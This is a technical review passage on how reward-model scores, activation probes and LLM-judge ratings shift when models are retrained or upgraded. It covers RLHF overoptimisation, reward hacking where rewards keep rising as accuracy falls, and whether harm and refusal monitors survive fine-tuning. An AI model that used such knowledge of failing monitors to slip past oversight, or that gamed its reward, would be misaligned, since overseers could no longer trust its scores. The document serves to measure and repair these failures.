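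Fixed thresholds need a further check when the prompts change, because they may keep a different share of the responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each reward model that kept 30% of the responses on one half of HelpSteer. These cut-offs kept 26–35% on the other half, but 46–60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The accepted responses had similar average ratings in both datasets, between about 3.2 and 3.4, so HelpSteer2 may contain more good responses. However, the ratings may not be comparable, because different people rated the two datasets under different rules. In either case, a team that needs a fixed number of responses would have to reset the cut-off.

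Better selection of preference data has not yet been shown to improve the trained model. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two filtered sets overlapped little, yet both trained models won 50–51% of comparisons with the model before this training. The test could easily have missed a difference, because one judge gave consistent verdicts on at most 27% of prompts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and the other on at most 12%.

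## Reward-model scores across training runs and rounds

Once trained, a reward model gives the same response almost the same score every time. A second model trained on the same data can give that response a quite different score, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Developers also replace reward models, often after each round of reinforcement learning. A project can therefore accumulate scores from several models that appear to share a scale but don't.

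### Same data, different random starts

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured the effect of chance by training 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled examples, using a different seed each time.

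On held-out examples of the familiar kind, the 25 models had similar accuracy. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. Models with the same accuracy can still disagree often. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of pairs would disagree on 60% of all pairs if their errors never overlapped.

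When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each scored 16 new responses to a prompt, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and chat answers and at every model size. Some of these cases were probably near-ties, where the choice hardly matters. But a model's top-scored response also got significantly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds than from models with the same pretraining seed. Reward models built on the same pretrained network therefore tend to overrate the same responses, so comparing them only with one another hides part of the error.

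Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed. They sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and fell most when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak.

### How much a harmless offset could explain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much the scores vary. They partly trained a reward model built on Gemma-2B, then froze everything except the head, the final step, which turns 2,048 activations into a score. They added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs.

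For the preferred responses in four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large because a 2-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred.

Some of this variance may be harmless, because each head has its own free offset for every prompt. Suppose head i's score for a response differs from the average head's by cᵢ + eᵢ. The offset cᵢ is the same for both responses to a prompt, while eᵢ is specific to one response. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's cancels cᵢ and leaves two of the specific errors. If these are independent and equally large,

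variance of scores = Var(c) + Var(e)

variance of score differences = 2 × Var(e)

so the share of the score variance that comes from the offset is

share = 1 − (variance of differences) / (2 × variance of scores)

If the scores have a variance of 4, the offset explains all of that variance when the differences have zero variance, 75% when their variance is 2, and none when it is 8. Banerjee and colleagues found substantial variance in the differences, so the offset can't explain all of the score variance, but it could still explain a large part.

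They conclude that the heads learned different preferences, but the variance alone doesn't show this. If one head puts the preferred response 2 points ahead and another puts it 4 points ahead, the differences vary but both heads agree on the order. Counting the pairs that the heads order differently would show whether their preferences differ. The size of the variance is also specific to this set-up. The shared frozen network probably makes the heads more alike than separately trained models would be. But the added heads started from random values and trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variance may be left over from those values.

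### Ensemble disagreement as a warning sign

If reward models make different mistakes, a response they disagree on is suspect. An ensemble of models can penalise such responses, for example by taking the lowest score each response receives. But each model's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, which can change the response the ensemble prefers. Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and model 2 gives them 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to both of model 2's scores leaves its own preference unchanged, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so A wins. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which gives all the models roughly the same zero point.

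Their ensembles of five models outperformed single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. Banerjee and colleagues instead used disagreement to adjust the penalty for drift, making it larger where their ten heads disagreed. Of the 80 copies of GPT-2 they trained with this method, 5% ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% of the 80 trained without it. The average reward was about the same. They measured disagreement by the variance of the raw scores, so the method also penalised harmless differences in offset. Using the variance of each response's lead over a fixed reference response would avoid that.

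Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a score is right. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that every member of an ensemble shared. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat models overused stock formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with four different language models as evaluators. The average reward they gave kept rising during long training, even after accuracy on school maths problems began to fall.

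Disagreement within an ensemble has also been a poor guide to which responses need human labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that it did not help select them, though this result comes from only three training runs. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing at random.

### Why high scores become unreliable

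A single reward model can also become less reliable during reinforcement learning even though its weights don't change. One cause is that training makes high-scoring responses more likely, which reinforces scoring errors along with true quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality, and the other point is error.

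The other cause is that the reward model was trained on a different kind of response from those it later scores. Developers usually collect comparisons of responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data of this kind may not solve the problem. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, it will make some errors, and training keeps them small on the original model's responses. A reward model with different parameters would fit the later responses better, but training would not produce it even with unlimited comparisons of the early ones.

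The gaps between scores can shrink too. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the difference in reward. The variance of these differences fell as reinforcement learning progressed. The researchers conclude that the reward model could no longer tell the responses apart, which would be resolution loss. But reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses more alike, which would also shrink the gaps and could explain some of the falling rank correlation in the T5 experiments. Separating the two explanations would require an outside measure of quality.

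The proposed remedy, MetaRM, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons without new labels. Each update first adjusts the weights in the direction that spreads out the scores of the new responses. It then uses those adjusted weights to calculate a change that would reduce the error on the old comparisons, and applies that change to the unadjusted weights. Old comparisons that also help to separate the new responses therefore have more influence. In human evaluations, the resulting chat model's win rate against the original on harmlessness rose from 48% to 63% and 72% over three rounds, then fell to 68%. Summaries improved for four rounds before declining. The gains may have ended because spreading scores further apart does not necessarily make them more accurate.

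Some rewards remain stable during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct, using 25,600 answers that a language model produced during training. The judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and the gap between its average reward and the true accuracy stayed flat throughout. This direct check was possible at every stage because the questions had an answer key, which doesn't exist for helpfulness.

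### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The usual response to drift is to collect new comparisons from the latest language model, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters and also supplied the reference score. In each round, they used it to label responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, on those labels.

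The gap between the small model's reward and the reference score narrowed with each round, though by less after the third. In the first round, the reference score dropped sharply below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the reference score stayed positive at similar distances, but some overoptimisation remained, with the small model's reward rising without a matching rise in the reference score.

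Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data by round four as in round one. But fresh data also helps in its own right, since training only on the newest comparisons, with no increase in quantity, gave much better results than the first round.

The most reliable procedure also restarted the language model from its original version in every round. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, the language model became overoptimised again in round two. Training with better reward models in rounds three and four did not undo this, and the average reference score was no higher than zero in both rounds.

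*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can even reinforce errors, because the language model produces the data the reward model learns from. In a small simulation, the learner first approached the best action and then drifted away from it. This was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The two results may differ largely because the simulated reward model learned from only the 50 most recent examples, whereas the pooled data in the four-round study kept the early comparisons.

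Gauthier and colleagues use the change in scores between successive reward models as a correction. If a response's lead over a reference response shrinks after retraining, the older model probably scored it too high, so the method makes it less likely to be selected. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, the corrected version won 54.6% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated training. A version that used the source of the preference labels directly won 63.2%, so the change in scores was only a rough substitute for knowing the error.

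New labels also have to give the reward model information it doesn't already have. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that repeatedly updating a reward model's head on labels derived from its own scores brought only limited gains. Adding information from the language model being trained helped much more.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of fresh comparisons without paying for any. They give more weight to old pairs that the current language model would be likely to produce:

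weight = [π_now(preferred) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(preferred) × π_old(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that a model writes a given response. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. In theory, with enough data, training on the weighted pairs gives the reward model that best fits the current model's responses.

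Training alternated between updating the reward model and reinforcement learning, for three stages in all. A separate, larger reward model compared the final responses with fixed reference responses. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain was smaller for a chatbot of the same size, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement, because at each stage the method also starts penalising drift from the latest model instead of the original. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the drift penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The experiments also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. This would turn a weight of a million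 into 1.014, so the correction used was far milder than the one in the theory.

### A reward of 3 in round one and in round two

In the four-round study, every reward model started from the same base with a new random head, so its scores need not have the same zero point as the previous model's. If the language model's responses averaged 3 points in both round one and round two, each time from that round's reward model, the equal averages would not show that the responses had failed to improve.

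An invented example shows what a fixed reference response adds. People wrote it before round one, and both reward models score it.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's response | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixed reference response | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Lead over the reference | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of being preferred | 88% | 62% |

The offset doesn't affect the leads, so they are more informative than the two 3s. But they still come from two different models. The response may have got worse, or the second reward model may have learned to stop overrating it. To find out whether the responses changed, a team has to score both rounds' responses with the same model, preferably one that neither round used for training. To find out whether the reward model changed, the team has to score the same responses with both models.

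Win rates against fixed references, like those Ackermann and colleagues report, remove the offset and the size of a scoring unit, because they count only which response scored higher. They are comparable between rounds if the references, the prompts and the comparing model stay the same. Rank agreement within each prompt also removes offset and unit size when comparing two reward models. The test responses should include recent ones, since the 25 T5 models looked alike on familiar data. A team can also retrain the old reward model on its old data with another seed and measure how much the ranking changes. This change is the training equivalent of repeat noise, and a new reward model's ranking has to differ from the old one's by more than that before the difference can be attributed to the new data.

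Wolf and colleagues rescale scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing two reward models on the same responses, which removes any overall shift or change of unit. But if a team rescaled each round's scores separately, the average would be 0 every time, even if the responses had improved. Wolf and colleagues then compare the two models' overall score distributions. A distribution can stay the same while individual responses swap places, as judge B's histogram did in the earlier example.

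### Comparing reward models before training

Work from November 2026 uses old and new scores together to predict the effect of a replacement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current language model and score them with both reward models. For each feature of a response, such as its length or number of list markers, they calculate

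predicted change = κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is taken within each prompt, so each prompt's offset cancels, and κ is a constant that reflects how far training moves the model. Suppose four responses to a prompt have 0, 0, 10 and 10 list markers, and their scores rise by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points. The covariance is 2.5, so the forecast is that the model will use more lists.

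To isolate the effect of changed preferences, the researchers retrained the original reward model on its own predictions as a placebo, then made versions that rewarded features such as headings and lists more or less. They put every model's scores on one scale by subtracting the original model's mean (6.639) and dividing by its standard deviation (2.161). Using the same constants for every model preserves real changes in the scores, including changes in spread. The spread of scores within a prompt differed between the edited models by a factor of up to 1.56. Under the training method they used, a wider spread works like a higher learning rate.

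The forecast also worked for three ordinary upgrades, in which reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons replaced one trained on 3,000. All seven of its consistent predictions of direction were correct, and it explained 66% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 training steps.

Forecasts of quality held up less well. Wang and colleagues predicted how each edit would change the gap between the original model's reward and the average reward from two stronger models. For the six edits they analysed, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 over steps 20–30. By steps 160–200 it was −0.77, so a team that chose among these edits after a short trial would have chosen badly. The three ordinary upgrades kept their predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in six. All the experiments used a single language model with 1.7 billion parameters.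 The forecast is based on responses the model gives before training, and Wang and colleagues recommend sampling new ones and recalculating it partway through.

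## Reading scores from internal activations after retraining

Training can change a judge's ratings and a model's stated confidence, so a team might prefer to read scores from the activations instead. Probes on some judges' activations predicted human verdicts better than the judges' stated verdicts did. But each probe was applied to the same model its training data came from. A team that trains the model further needs to know whether the old probe still works.

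Most of the probes in the studies below detect whether an AI wrote a text, whether a request is harmful, or which words appeared in a story. None of the studies followed a probe for a judge's rating or for stated confidence through further training. The closest to a confidence score is a probe that predicts a model's chance of answering a question correctly.

### A direction and a threshold

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds an offset:

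score = w · x + b

The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations x, and the score measures how far x lies along that direction. With a threshold of zero, the probe labels every answer with a positive score as good. Changes to x at right angles to w do not affect the score.

If training adds the same amount δ to the activations for every answer, every score moves by w · δ. The answers keep their order, but a threshold set before training can misclassify some of them. If training changes which direction separates good answers from bad ones, the order can change too.

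In this invented example, the model has two activations. The probe uses only the first, x₁, and its score is x₁ − 2. Answers A and B are good, and C and D are bad.

| | Original activations | Score | After a shift | Score | After a change of direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 2 | (2.5, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 4) | −1 |
| B | (3, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 2) | −0.5 | (2, 3) | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | −1 | (−0.5, 1) | −2.5 | (1, 1) | −1 |
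| D | (0, 2) | −2 | (−1.5, 2) | −3.5 | (2, 0) | 0 |

After the shift, both good answers still score higher than both bad ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But B now scores below the threshold, so the team needs a lower one, such as −1.5. In the last two columns, the two activations have exchanged roles. The old probe's AUROC drops to 0.5, the same as guessing, but a new probe with the score x₂ − 2 would separate the answers perfectly, because the model's activations still contain the information needed to tell them apart.

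A model's representation is the information in its activations and how they encode it. Its readout is how it turns that information into an answer. A probe is a second readout, and it stays frozen while training changes the model's own readout.

### Judging who wrote a text

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared six open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. The models' main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Each prompt gave the text before the question, and the model's score was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human".

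The study measures how well a score separates the two kinds of text with d′, calculated here from the AUROC:

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1. A negative d′ means the score tends to be higher for human texts than for AI texts. Like AUROC, d′ does not depend on the threshold.

New probes trained on each model separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often close to zero or negative. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

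Laubrock tested whether the representation had also changed by training probes on one version of each model and testing them on the other. When the probes read activations at the words of the text, switching versions lowered their performance by an average of at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. At the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the drop grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the top third of the network.

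The loss measured at the text is small partly because most of the probes for the newspaper segments and textbook summaries had already reached the highest d′ the test could measure, which can hide a decline. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss there was still only 0.16. Simple word-frequency classifiers did about as well as the probes, so the probes may rely mostly on vocabulary. Post-training is unlikely to change how the model encodes it.

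The test also doesn't measure whether thresholds carry over between versions, because Laubrock standardised each version's activations with their own mean and spread before applying a probe to the other version. This removes an origin shift like the one in the example.

### The same information, used differently

Activation patching between versions of the same model gives more direct evidence of a changed readout. On the textbook summaries, the answers of Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base model halfway through the network left the base model's d′ at 0.43, but inserting those for the question and answer cue that follow the text lowered it to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the fine-tuned model's d′ to 0.41.

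OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern, so by the middle of these networks the difference was in how the models used the text to answer. Fine-tuning also changed the representation of the text, since in Apertus's lower layers the fine-tuned activations for the text alone transferred 22–46% of the difference. The −0.42 is worse than either original model's result, so the effect sizes need some caution.

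A changed readout can improve a model's answers. Laubrock also had the models judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." New probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in Apertus both before and after fine-tuning, while the d′ of its answers rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed the activations that represent the statement. Inserting only those changed activations into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement.

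Post-training also changed the scale of the answers. If the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt is 80% instead of 20%, an ideal judge's log-odds for every text should be higher by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. The amounts depended on the wording, but a cut-off on these log-odds would need to be set again after post-training.

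Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the labelled judgments raised the answers' d′ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers on the chats. Training on the labels seems to have led the model to use a signal it already represented, even for chats, where that signal is misleading.

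Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last position, the loss on the newspaper segments was 2.09 d′ after training with correct labels and 0.86 d′ after training with random labels, even though random labels made the answers to those segments no better or worse than having no labels. A probe at the last position may therefore stop working even when the model's answers don't change.

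### Probes that fell to chance

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes can fail quickly when a model is trained further. The probes read story details, such as a character's name or the place, from small models with eight layers and 256 activations per layer. These models had been trained from scratch on stories made from a template. After 1,500 further training steps, the probes, which were left unchanged, were near chance in all three runs.

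The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same stories through the old and new models, recorded about 7,000 pairs of activations and fitted a map between them:

x_old ≈ A x_new + c

The matrix A corrects changes of direction and scale, and c corrects a shift. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance without new labels. This worked in all nine cases, including probes moved between separately trained models. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or mixed the activations.

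The mapped score, w · (A x_new + c) + b, is a linear function of the new activations, so it can't do better than the best new linear probe. If new linear probes fail too, the map can't help.

In another experiment, Dingeto trained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to keep 64 chosen words readable from its activations, then continued training without that goal. The further training changed the representation itself and made the words harder to read. The AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, compared with 0.78 in a model that had never had the special training.

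### Probes that survived a rotation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from the same base. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

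The direction from the average activation for safe requests to the average for unsafe ones rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the original probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words (e.g. killing a Python process and killing a person). Fitting a new probe to each successor model would have raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033.

If both classes form round clouds of equal spread, a rotation of θ should leave cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% for 30°. The distilled models kept 88–98%, more than their angles predicted. Part of the rotation was probably in directions to which the probe gives no weight. AUROC also changes slowly at this level, since losing a tenth of the separation lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.88.

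The default threshold did not carry over as well to the distilled models. When Tsatsos tested the probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous, they flagged 29–42% at this threshold in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. The AUROC for separating these requests from truly harmful ones changed by at most 0.042, so it did not reflect the increase in false positives.

### Predicting the chance of a right answer

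The closest evidence on confidence is in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026). They estimated the model's success rate on each question by sampling several answers, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations for the question alone. The probe therefore predicts accuracy before the model answers, and doesn't measure the confidence the model would state.

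A probe trained on OLMo 3 7B after 200,000 steps of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.764, averaged over six benchmarks. The same probe reached 0.751 on the last pretraining checkpoint, more than a million steps later. In Apertus 8B, a probe trained on an early checkpoint reached 0.743 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.786 for a probe trained on the final checkpoint itself.

These probes were small transformers that read every layer. A linear version reached only 0.58 on the checkpoint where Liu and colleagues compared the two, so the result is weak evidence about linear probes. Some of the stability may also come from the questions. Hard questions tend to stay hard as a model improves, so a probe that mainly recognises difficulty would still work well after retraining, even if it had learned little about the model. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the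 questions would test this. The classifier's scores could not change when the model is retrained, because it doesn't use the model's activations.

The researchers also added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint. At the higher noise level, the model's true average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, while the predicted average fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The predictions still ranked the questions almost as well as before (AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.760), but they were now about 16 points too high on average.

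### Why some probes last longer

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test, with 2,520 combinations of model, quantity, update, layer and probe. After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, the AUROC of a frozen linear probe fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and in 54% of cases after LoRA on a quantized model.

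| Study | Quantity read | Where the probe reads | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laubrock | Human or AI author | Words of the text, or last position | Full post-training |
| Dingeto | Words in a story | Fixed point in the story | Further training of a small model |
| Tsatsos | Harmful request | Last eight tokens of a plain prompt | Distillation or instruction tuning |
| Liu and colleagues | Chance of a right answer | Whole question, all layers | Further pretraining |
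| Duan | Harm, high stakes, privacy or refusal | Last token of a chat prompt | Quantization or LoRA |

How well a probe holds up after retraining depends partly on what it measures. Across all updates, 57% of Duan's probes for personal information had large drops, compared with only 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because about half of Duan's harmfulness probes dropped this much after fine-tuning, while those in Tsatsos's study kept working on both kinds of successor.

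Token position may explain part of that difference. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to answer, and Laubrock found the largest losses at the equivalent position. Tsatsos averaged activations over the end of the request itself, without a chat format. But Duan and Tsatsos also used different models, layers and training data, and neither varied the position alone. A probe for a rating or confidence score would often read the position just before the number, so such a probe needs particular care after the model is updated.

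The length of training matters too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output, but their internal representations of the rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language behaved similarly.

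The two times depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Steps in a consistent direction cover a distance of about ηt after t steps, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. Random steps partly cancel and cover only about η√t, so the time is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found that the time for behaviour to change follows 1/η and the time for representations to drift follows 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time for behaviour to change and quadruple the time for representations to drift. This difference may be why post-training can change a model's answers while leaving its representation of the text mostly intact. Dingeto's models were much smaller and were trained from scratch, so their representations may have been less settled.

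### Realigning or refitting a probe

Most of the losses Duan measured could be repaired. In a sample of 42 cases, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, a map between old and new activations, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUROC of 0.855.

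Such a map suits quantities that don't depend on the model, such as who wrote a text or whether a request is harmful. But training can change a model's chance of being right, and the map can hide that change. Fitting the map by least squares gives the mapped activations the same average as the old ones on the texts used for fitting, so a linear probe's average score on those texts also stays the same. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, a linear confidence probe that averaged 50% on the questions used to fit the map would still average 50% on them after realignment. To correct the probe's average, the team has to grade a sample of the new model's answers.

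## Replacing a judge with its next version

Teams that rate answers with a judge model eventually have to replace it, sometimes at short notice. Partway through Sunkavalli's comparison of essay judges, the provider cut off the study's access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. A team in that position usually switches to the next version and keeps the same prompt, scale and pass mark.

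Sunkavalli's results show how much the marks can move. Five pairs of older and newer judges marked the same Brazilian essays out of 1000.

| Upgrade | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet upgrades moved marks in opposite directions, so the effect of one upgrade does not reliably predict the effect of the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups that wrote equally well, the average mark would fall by 133 points. Correcting each version separately against 100 human-marked essays removes this false decline on average, though a single correction is typically off by about 7 points.

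### Three upgrades, one set of proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades for a shifted scale, a changed order and a loss of resolution. Their formula distinguishes the first from the other two. They downloaded both versions of each open-weight model, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. The upgrades were from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (both 27 billion parameters), from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (both 24 billion), and from Gemma 3 (27 billion) to Gemma 4 (31 billion).

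The judges rated research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions. Each proposal came with human reviewers' scores and a record of any problems the reviewers had confirmed. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Clear cases show whether a judge can tell good from bad, but they aren't typical, so the judges also scored a larger pool chosen without regard to known flaws. This pool had 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

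Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages. They fixed each stage's prompts, settings and analysis code before the judges produced any output for it, so they could not choose an analysis for its result. However, they also logged 17 amendments and ran some analyses after seeing the data, so the evidence for the shifts is stronger than the evidence for some of the explanations.

The table expresses each shift as a number of standard deviations of the two versions' scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within each group. The last three rows compare how the judges ranked the pool.

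| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Kendall's τ, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Kendall's τ, old with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Kendall's τ, new with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

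The Qwen upgrade mostly shifted ratings up by a similar amount, roughly half a point on both the anchors and the pool. The two versions' rankings of the proposals agreed almost as closely as rankings from two runs of the same version. The old version had underrated clean proposals, so some of the increase was a correction.

Gemma's average change is much less informative. The new version was stricter on the anchors, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For the pool, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. Large shifts in opposite directions also offset each other in the average. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

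A judge that has become better at telling good proposals from bad would reorder them. Gemma 4's scores agreed most closely with the reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that rejected any judge that reordered its items would have rejected Gemma 4.

### A judge that gives nearly everything the same score

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so two picked at random had about an 86% chance of tying (0.93 × 0.93). At most 7% of the proposals could score higher than the tied group, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would fill most of a top-30% list. In Zhang and Yang's main table, 59% of that list changes with the upgrade, but a later analysis in the same paper implies about 34%. Because of the ties, both figures are weak evidence about the judge's preferences.

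The judge still responded to the proposals' content. Its written reasons differed between proposals and shared very few three-word phrases. When asked only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for clean ones (8.75 compared with 8.0), which its predecessor had not done. Someone spot-checking its explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Rewording the rubric helped, but changing the temperature did not. After the rewording, the share of anchor proposals given the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. Separation on the anchors rose to between 0.92 and 1.64, compared with 0.73 for the old judge with the original wording. The new judge's scores were still more bunched than the old judge's.

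Zhang and Yang also had the judges review 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with an inserted bug. On this task, Mistral 3.2 gave its most common score only 31% of the time. It was much more lenient than 3.1 but separated clean code from buggy code almost as well. Qwen's shift was close to zero. An upgrade can therefore pass a test on one task and fail on another, so the anchors have to come from the task the judge will do.

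### Giving both versions the same facts

The new judges may have scored differently because they had more information about a proposal's subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had another model, Phi-4, extract five or six neutral facts from each proposal, such as which algorithm it would modify and which datasets it would use. Both versions then rated the proposal with these facts attached.

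Adding any text to a prompt can change a rating, so the researchers also made placebo packets of about the same size. The placebo for a proposal on reinforcement learning included a textbook definition of reinforcement learning, which adds no information about the proposal.

| Shift between versions | No packet | Real facts | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 proposals | 0.32 more lenient | 0.24 more lenient | 0.15 more lenient |
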